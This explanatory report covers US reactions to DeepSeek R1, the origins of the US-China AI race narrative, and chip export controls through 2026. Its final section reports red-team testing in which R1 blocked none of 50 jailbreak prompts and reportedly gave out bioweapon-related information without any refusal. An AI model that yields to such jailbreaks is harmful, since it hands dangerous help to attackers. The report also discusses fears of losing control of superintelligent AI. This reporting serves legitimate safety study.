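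He was less alarmed in the rest of his remarks. The Hill reported that he also thought R1 "could be very much a positive development", because companies might get the same results for less money. Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasted this with House Speaker Mike Johnson's harsher tone.

Trump used R1 as a new argument for deregulation, which he had already decided on. He promised to "unleash our tech companies", as quoted by Townhall, a conservative news site. In the same speech, he said he had revoked Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" the week before, according to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*.

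David Sacks made the same argument in more detail, saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The order's main safety provision is a poor example of a rule that hamstrung companies, because it only required them to report test results and would not have applied to a model trained with as little computing power as R1.

In his longer speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the ultimate goal" and said the United States must not let China reach it first. He asked Congress for the legislation and investment "necessary for the U.S. to win".

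Schumer had said much of this before. In late 2023, he called China the only country that would compete with the United States on AI, FedScoop reported. He also led a group of four senators who wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on developing AI, according to Blaze Media's *Schumer leads bipartisan group in a push to invest $32 billion*.

But Schumer had also said that the government must act quickly to regulate AI companies, as Jalonick (2023) reported in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. He later held a forum for senators on guarding against "doomsday scenarios" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*). When his group published its plan for AI policy in 2024, he described its work as an effort to "enhance but also regulate this technology" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer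 Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*).

Schumer's longer speech on DeepSeek mentions neither regulation nor long-term risk. Even this speech is short, and he may have left out what did not suit the occasion, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. It is still the clearest case among these reactions of a politician dropping safety from his message after R1.

John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, also spoke of a wake-up call and said that "we've got to step up our game", as quoted by R Street. He named no policy, so his remarks can't be compared with his earlier positions. Trump, Sacks and Schumer each used R1 to support something they already favoured. They could do so within a day or two because Americans had been describing AI as a race with China for more than seven years.

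### Where the race narrative came from

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some Americans took this as the start of a new period of technological competition, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020).

Companies soon began using the idea. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, says that in 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 about a scandal over users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese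 companies.

The narrative gained official authority in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It reported that "America's technological predominance" was "under threat", in words quoted by *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). Transformer lists its main recommendations:

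- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies;
- tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was later among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that officials' concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

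By the end of 2024, the idea of an AI race with China had support in both parties and on official commissions. A bipartisan House task force concluded that the country "must take active steps to safeguard our current leadership position", according to R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The same paper cites an Axios article of 18 January 2025, two days before R1 came out. According to Transformer, the Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

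In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the most ambitious case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner decisive power over everyone else. He concluded that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants.

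Aschenbrenner's argument was partly about safety. He wrote that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" some of it by slowing down to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence, that Washington could then pressure or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences, and that American leaders would choose to use their lead for safety. The third assumption matters most for how many resources go to safety. In their January 2025 remarks, neither Trump nor Schumer mentioned using a lead to make AI safer.

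Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion.

#### The campaign against SB 1047

Months before R1's release, opponents of AI regulation used the race with China to argue against a California safety bill. The bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their state legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Opponents had other objections too, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him.

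Leach found that "AI nationalism" was a theme of the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. In one example, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Gupta objected that China regulated AI too heavily, while Sacks implied that China would not burden its companies as Biden had burdened American ones. These descriptions of China are hard to reconcile, but both men used them to argue against rules in the United States.

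#### Who built the narrative

Transformer puts most of the responsibility for the race framing on technology companies and investors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise describes industry and national security figures using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and gives more weight to governments, concluding that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the framing because they saw AI's military uses as vital to national security.

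The two accounts are compatible. Officials had security reasons to worry about China, and companies had commercial reasons to encourage that worry. A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim but does not make it false. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which its article names among the organisations that shaped Biden's China policy.

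### Other readings of the same week

Several commentators immediately rejected the Sputnik label. Atalan pointed out that the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek depended on American chips and drew on American research. He also thought a single satellite launch was a bad model for a competition in which each side keeps building on the other's published work.

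His advice was still about how to win. He wanted the United States to expand its AI infrastructure, support open-source development and replace blanket export controls with more targeted ones. Otherwise, he warned, the next Chinese breakthrough "may actually become a Sputnik-level event". He also recommended testing programmes, but mainly to find bias in models and build public trust.

Roberts was more sceptical that China was catching up. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the October 2023 controls covered them, so the controls might not yet have had their full effect. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could apply the rest with far more computing power.

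Roberts saw two ways China might really surpass the United States, neither of them much like a chatbot reaching the top of an app chart. Chinese companies could spread cheap AI through the economy faster, and Americans would be slow to notice the productivity gains. Or Chinese scientists could succeed with another approach to advanced AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies kept relying on scale.

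#### Containment as an illusion

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and *New York Times* columnist, thought both parties had drawn the wrong lesson. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, she argued that the United States could never have contained AI by restricting chips. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and inspecting laboratories, but a trained AI model is a file that people can copy endlessly, and some fit on a USB stick. She wanted governments to prepare for AI that was already cheap and widely available, by strengthening computer networks against attack and protecting people's rights from companies and states that use it.

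Her argument is convincing for finished models, since no government could recall R1's parameters once DeepSeek had published them. It is weaker for future models, because training a strong base model still took many advanced chips, and DeepSeek's founder complained that he could not get enough. Chip controls might therefore still slow the development of the next model.

#### The case for a global ban

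Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and campaigns against superintelligence, read R1 as a warning about safety. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher*, he argued that R1 had relied on engineering tricks that other teams could easily repeat, not a deep scientific breakthrough. Without restrictions, he wrote, any American innovation would reach other countries within months, so a national lead was a "fleeting illusion". He believed that nobody knew how to control AI smarter than humans, and that whoever built it first would lose control of it. He proposed an international ban on developing superintelligence, with countries monitoring one another as they do for chemical weapons.

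R1 came out just over four months after o1-preview, which supports his point about speed. But easy copying also makes a ban harder to enforce. Rendall and colleagues, who share Leahy's worry about losing control, note that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Leahy hoped that Trump would negotiate the ban and named Sacks as one of the people around the president who were concerned about AGI. Meanwhile, Sacks was citing R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's safety order. Leahy's article shows that R1 could be seen as a safety issue at the time, but none of the five Americans whose reactions are described above saw it that way.

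#### Readings in China and online

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. American officials treated DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence that chip controls had gaps, and therefore as a reason for more controls. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua treated the same chips as proof that the American blockade had failed.

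Ordinary users were less interested in national victory. On the American site Reddit, discussion of the chips centred on Nvidia's share price. On the Chinese site Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also said it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. These posts suggest that people could be impressed by R1 without seeing it mainly as part of a contest between states, though technology enthusiasts on two websites don't represent the public of either country.

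### Whether China is racing

Most American reactions were based on the assumption that China was trying to beat the United States to AGI or to general dominance in AI. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, challenges that assumption, and Transformer's account draws largely on it. The paper traces how the American technology industry promoted the race narrative to support policies it wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a separate book chapter, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

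The main evidence for this view is what the Chinese government has published and what it has not done. Transformer sets out several points:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its aim is to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
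- The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would need.
- Chinese companies have far less money. Zhipu AI, a leading developer, raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and share listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. R1 is a good example, since DeepSeek gave away both the model and the method. Atalan instead saw this openness as a sign that Beijing expected to benefit when others improved on Chinese models. He also thought the government had probably orchestrated the release of R1 and three other Chinese models just before the Lunar New Year. He offered no direct evidence, and companies hurrying to finish before the holiday would have produced the same pattern.

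On the other side, Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have declared AGI to be their goal. Roberts considered DeepSeek's focus on AGI an exception in an industry mostly concerned with selling products. Even as an exception, DeepSeek could matter a great deal if it catches up.

Chinese capabilities have also grown quickly. The three other Chinese labs that released models around the same time as R1 also claimed to match or beat o1 on important tests. The best American models were still clearly ahead in late 2026, but the gap was small enough that a decision by the Chinese government to pursue AGI seriously could have consequences fairly soon.

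Chinese leaders do talk about competition. R Street quotes President Xi Jinping as predicting in 2021 that the contest for technological dominance would "grow unprecedentedly fierce". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. According to Liu and Widder, Xinhua celebrated R1 in February 2025 as a sudden arrival that had put China ahead of the United States. Xinhua's article makes it hard to argue that only Americans describe AI as a race, but it doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is about superintelligence and world dominance.

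The two sides are partly arguing about different things. There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and sees the United States as its main competitor. There is much less evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI first to gain lasting power over other countries. Public documents cannot show for certain whether it is, because a government running such a programme might well hide it. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

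China's intentions could also change, and people on both sides of the dispute think they might. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would in time "[wake] up to AGI", and he wanted the United States to build a large lead before then. If he is right, waiting for proof of Chinese intentions would waste that lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend restraint and joint research on safety, because they fear that American talk of a race could itself persuade China to join one. If they are right, the United States could bring about Chinese competition by acting before it has proof.

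Some well-known advocates of competing with China have acknowledged the danger. Alexandr Wang, whose newspaper advertisement had told Trump that America must win the "AI War", wrote a paper in 2025 with Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warned that a future race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind.

If China decided to race, there would probably be signs of it even without an announcement. The government would need to bring scarce chips under central control, and it would have reason to stop companies such as DeepSeek from publishing their best models. If a company did stop publishing, that alone would be ambiguous, since it might have done so to make more money.

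## Chip export controls after R1, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. After R1 came out, people who wanted stricter export controls cited it to argue that DeepSeek had obtained too many good chips, while those who wanted looser controls argued that it showed the company could manage without the best ones.

### Amodei's case for stricter controls

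Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 became famous, and he thought R1 made them "even more existentially important". He argued that cheaper training would not make chips matter less, because AI companies spend the savings on better models. More capable models are so valuable, he reasoned, that a company planning to spend $10 million on training would still spend at least that much if a new technique halved the cost. He expected American and Chinese companies to all adopt DeepSeek's techniques, and those with the most chips to still build the best models.

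He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smuggling could not supply that many chips. He wrote that people can hide $1 billion of trade, but that hiding $10 billion is hard and a million chips may be difficult to move in secret. He did not believe the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

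Amodei therefore thought the outcome depended on whether China got millions of chips. If it did, both China and the United States would have extremely powerful AI, and he feared that China would pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. He thought their temporary lead might then become lasting, because AI can help build better AI, but he was not sure.

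In his R1 essay, Amodei justified the lead on military grounds and didn't discuss using it to make AI safer. He later connected chip controls with safety in a 2026 essay, described in The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models to study their risks, and again called for tighter chip controls.

DeepSeek's own chips are ambiguous evidence about the export controls. The company reportedly owned 50,000, including H100s, H800s and H20s. BIS had never allowed H100s into China, so any that DeepSeek had were probably smuggled, although Nvidia said the company's work complied fully with the controls. The H800s and H20s were probably legal when DeepSeek got them. Amodei thought this mix showed that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. But he also guessed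 that the big American companies had just two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If so, the controls had barely constrained DeepSeek by January 2025, and R1 is weak evidence of how a company fares when it is short of chips.

Amodei's essay also overlooked chip rental. A Chinese company could legally use banned chips over the internet if they were in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an IFP estimate that overseas rental could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that IFP expected nearly a third to come from rental by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling. These are forecasts by an organisation that favours tighter controls. They support Amodei's claim that smuggling is too small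 to supply a national industry, but they also suggest that controls on shipments alone could not keep China short of chips.

### The case that controls made Chinese engineers more efficient

In January 2025, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the opposing argument that the United States had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips, and that R1 was the result.

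The best direct evidence is the scheduling DeepSeek's engineers designed for V3, which helped them cope with a connection that Nvidia had slowed only to satisfy the 2022 export rule.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern across Chinese research. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their emphasis, relative to American ones, towards work that saves computing power, such as compressing models, making inference more efficient and running AI on phones and other small devices. Jin and colleagues also suggest that the controls might favour open-weight models, because a developer that may lose access to foreign chips or services has more reason to want a model it can run and adapt itself. But the Chinese government was already promoting open-source software before the controls, so the controls can't be the only cause.

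Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations and credited its talented engineers. Every AI company looks for savings, and American ones had a strong incentive to copy those DeepSeek found. Even if Brookings is right about the cause of the innovations, the controls would backfire only if Chinese companies gained more from efficiency than they lost in computing power.

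Later Chinese models offer a test of the export controls, but the facts are disputed. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejected the allegations and Moonshot did not respond, The Straits Times reports. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. His claim is unconfirmed, and any of these companies that rented the chips abroad may not have broken any rules.

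If the claims are true, they support Amodei, because the companies best known for efficiency went to considerable trouble to get more and better chips, as he predicted. If they are false, Chinese developers came close to the best American models with inferior hardware, as one would expect from Brookings' argument.

### The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks at the White House argued that the United States does better when China depends on American chips. If Nvidia cannot sell there, they reasoned, Chinese developers will buy from Huawei and help it become a serious competitor. Nvidia stood to earn billions from such sales, but some of the dependence is real. Chinese engineers had themselves pointed out that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's CUDA software.

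Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, disputed the idea that Huawei was a close rival. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, he compared the two companies' published plans:

- Huawei's best chip was roughly as fast as an H100 on paper, or slightly slower, and Huawei planned nothing better until late 2027.
- Nvidia's best chip was already about four times as fast. By 2027 the plans implied a difference of 26 times.
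- To match Nvidia's total output of computing power in 2027, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips.

The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips. McGuire acknowledged that some analysts thought it could make millions, but even that would be a small fraction of 200 million. He had worked on this subject in government and was defending the policy, and company plans can change. Still, the gap is so large that his conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off.

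Huawei's history also supports McGuire. In 2019 it designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, at least on paper, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it produced no new AI chip until 2024, and that one was much worse relative to its rivals. McGuire thinks the main obstacle is that China cannot buy the extremely complex machinery needed to make advanced chips. If he is right, extra revenue from Chinese customers would do little to help Huawei catch up. American chips would also add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's, because Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can supply.

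McGuire also argued that once officials allow exports of any chip only slightly better than the best Chinese one, American chipmakers gain by exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. Shortly before the interview, Huang had said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking.

### The H20 and the worldwide rule, 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Amodei had asked for a ban on this chip in his essay on R1. R1 had strengthened the case for restricting the chip, because reasoning models need a lot of inference, the work the H20 does best. But the United States was also raising tariffs on Chinese goods steeply that month, so R1's influence on the decision is hard to separate from that of the trade war. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars for inventory it had made for China.

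In July, about three months after it began requiring licences for the H20, the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant them.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January, days before R1's release. The rule sorted countries into tiers, limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, and required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. By abandoning it, the Trump administration dropped the only broad American limit on chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies rented computing power.

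In autumn 2025 BIS also extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. Less than two months later it suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

### The H200 decision

Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. It has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, so it suits training as well as inference.

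BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), issued on 13 January, put this into effect. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications, and now they would judge each one separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Sales to China must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
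- Nvidia may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Importers pay a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on the way to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to what Huang and Sacks had argued.

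Reports have raised doubts about how carefully Kessler's agency checked the buyers. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, the *New York Times* visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Company records connected New Matrix's owners to an investment firm under American restrictions. The same article cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval for more than 400,000 H200s between them. That is eight times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly owned when it released R1.

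#### Why so few chips arrived

On 14 July 2026, six months after the rule, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then, Chinese import restrictions had become a bigger obstacle than American licences, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August the government let ByteDance and Tencent receive a limited number of H200s, but most of what each had permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

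Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of H200s and other chips of that generation for the three months to 25 October. In November Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip, about a fifth of the average price implied by Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's stock, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the number in Hong Kong is too high.

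On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason.

This outcome weakens the case for selling chips to China. Huang and Sacks's argument required the Chinese government to accept dependence on American chips, and the government mostly refused. The refusal also limited the harm that critics of the sales had feared, because Chinese companies received few of the chips they were allowed to buy.

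### Smuggling cases

Federal prosecutors pursued several large smuggling investigations over the same period. In the best-known case, in 2026, they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty.

A second investigation had greater political consequences. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore company rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal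 inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia also opened investigations.

In November 2026 Huang, the loudest advocate of sales to China, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

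### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November, within days of Huang's resignation, BIS released a rule covering rented chips. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen BIS release a rule it did not write.

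According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies if the customer has a Chinese parent company or comes from another country on an American restricted list, such as Russia. Exporters must keep records showing that the data centre checks who owns its customers. An operator that later starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company needs permission at that point. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

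BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 750 H100s or H200s would reach that limit. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, like the one DeepSeek used for V3, would have nearly three times the permitted total.

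With 750 chips, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours of training would take about five months. All the reasoning training that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1, about 147,000 chip-hours, would take eight days. The rule therefore wouldn't have prevented R1 if DeepSeek already had V3. It is a much more serious obstacle to the far larger training runs that Amodei had in mind. BIS applies the limit to the combined total for data centres that share work, so a company could not easily avoid it by splitting one training run between sites.

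#### The bill in Congress

Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill in 2025 to bring remote access under the export control law. The House passed it, but the Senate had not done so when the November rule came out. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

The rule achieves much of what Lawler wanted, but the administration can undo it without Congress, which it could not do with a law. Officials had already reversed the H20 requirement, dropped the Diffusion Rule and postponed the rule on subsidiaries, all within about a year. Senators have proposed further bills that would let Congress review chip licences for China, make the Commerce Department track where chips go, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers.

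#### China's response

The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The rule put at risk an unwritten bargain under which the United States had held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent during the day, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors apparently agreed with Amodei that Chinese developers needed American chips, and with Huang that restrictions would help Chinese chipmakers, though one day's trading is weak evidence for either.

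Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The two governments were also preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety, and NDTV Profit suggested that the chip dispute might affect it.

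The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. In December 2026, China could not buy Blackwell chips. It could still apply to buy H200s, but Nvidia was no longer shipping them. Chinese companies' main legal way to use better chips was to rent them abroad, which now required American permission above a fairly low limit.

### Accusations of distillation

Chip controls cannot stop a company from learning from a rival's model through its public service. In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a small model gained more from training on R1's solutions than from reinforcement learning, which shows why American companies worried.

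The accusation is more plausible for V3, whose pretraining data contained some OpenAI answers (by accident, DeepSeek says), than for R1's reasoning. The obvious model to copy for reasoning was o1, but OpenAI hid its chain of thought, and DeepSeek used no worked examples in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. None of this rules out deliberate copying at some stage. ChatGPT's text is all over the web, so the fact that a model sometimes writes like ChatGPT is poor evidence of deliberate copying. Records of suspicious accounts making huge numbers of requests would be better evidence, but OpenAI holds those and outsiders cannot check them.

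The American government later took up the complaint. The White House issued a memo on "industrial-scale" distillation on 23 April 2026, and officials threatened sanctions. The government has accused about half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of using distillation to reproduce the abilities of leading American models. China's government calls the accusations unfounded. The Straits Times points out that a settlement would require both countries to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper and on how to gather and confirm evidence.

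American policymakers have also discussed limits on Chinese open-weight models, and a source at a leading Chinese AI company told Nikkei Asia that developers there feared a ban, Singh reports. A ban would keep Chinese models out of American products, but it could not remove the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

### Whether policy tightened or loosened

| Date | Change in American policy | Effect on China's access |
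|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Looser |
| Autumn 2025 | Restrictions on subsidiaries of listed companies, then a postponement | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate | Tighter |
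| November 2026 | Licences for rented chips and for five more countries | Tighter |

The May 2026 guidance clarified a requirement from 2023, as Wise (2026) explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*. It therefore changed less than the other steps.

US policy loosened until early 2026, with the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy improving from the H20 to the H200. The United States then tightened policy by narrowing the routes through other countries, which it had previously left open. The November rule probably matters more to Chinese AI companies than the H200 licences, because they had been renting chips and had obtained few under the licences.

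Trade talks and the Megaspeed scandal explain the timing of these changes better than R1 does. Trump approved H200 exports after meeting Xi, BIS postponed the subsidiaries rule during negotiations, and the November rule followed Huang's fall. Both sides of the export control debate could use R1 as a good example, but it did not decide which side would win.

Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who accepts that can still favour either selling chips to China, to keep it dependent on them, or withholding them, to keep it behind. Neither policy added resources for AI safety. The November rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, but it does not require anyone to test the models those customers train.

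## Safety tests of R1 and government safety policy in 2025

Outside researchers first tested R1's safety after DeepSeek had released it, when it was too late to withdraw the model. The first results appeared within two weeks. Most researchers sent R1 harmful requests and counted how many it answered.

In an interview with ChinaTalk in early February 2025, Amodei described a test of whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily look up in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out such information. He thought models were not yet dangerous in this way but might be within a year or so.

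Amodei gave no scores and did not describe the questions. His complaint was about refusals, and he did not claim that R1 knew more than other models. The danger of a model that refuses nothing depends on what it knows. He ran a competitor of DeepSeek and argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview, so his account needs support from other tests. Many other tests support what he said about refusals.

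### How often R1 answered harmful requests

On 31 January 2025, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had tested R1 with 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 per cent of the time, according to Dyos (2025) in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test* adds that Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed 96 per cent of the time in the same comparison. If Llama faced the same 50 prompts, it blocked two of them.

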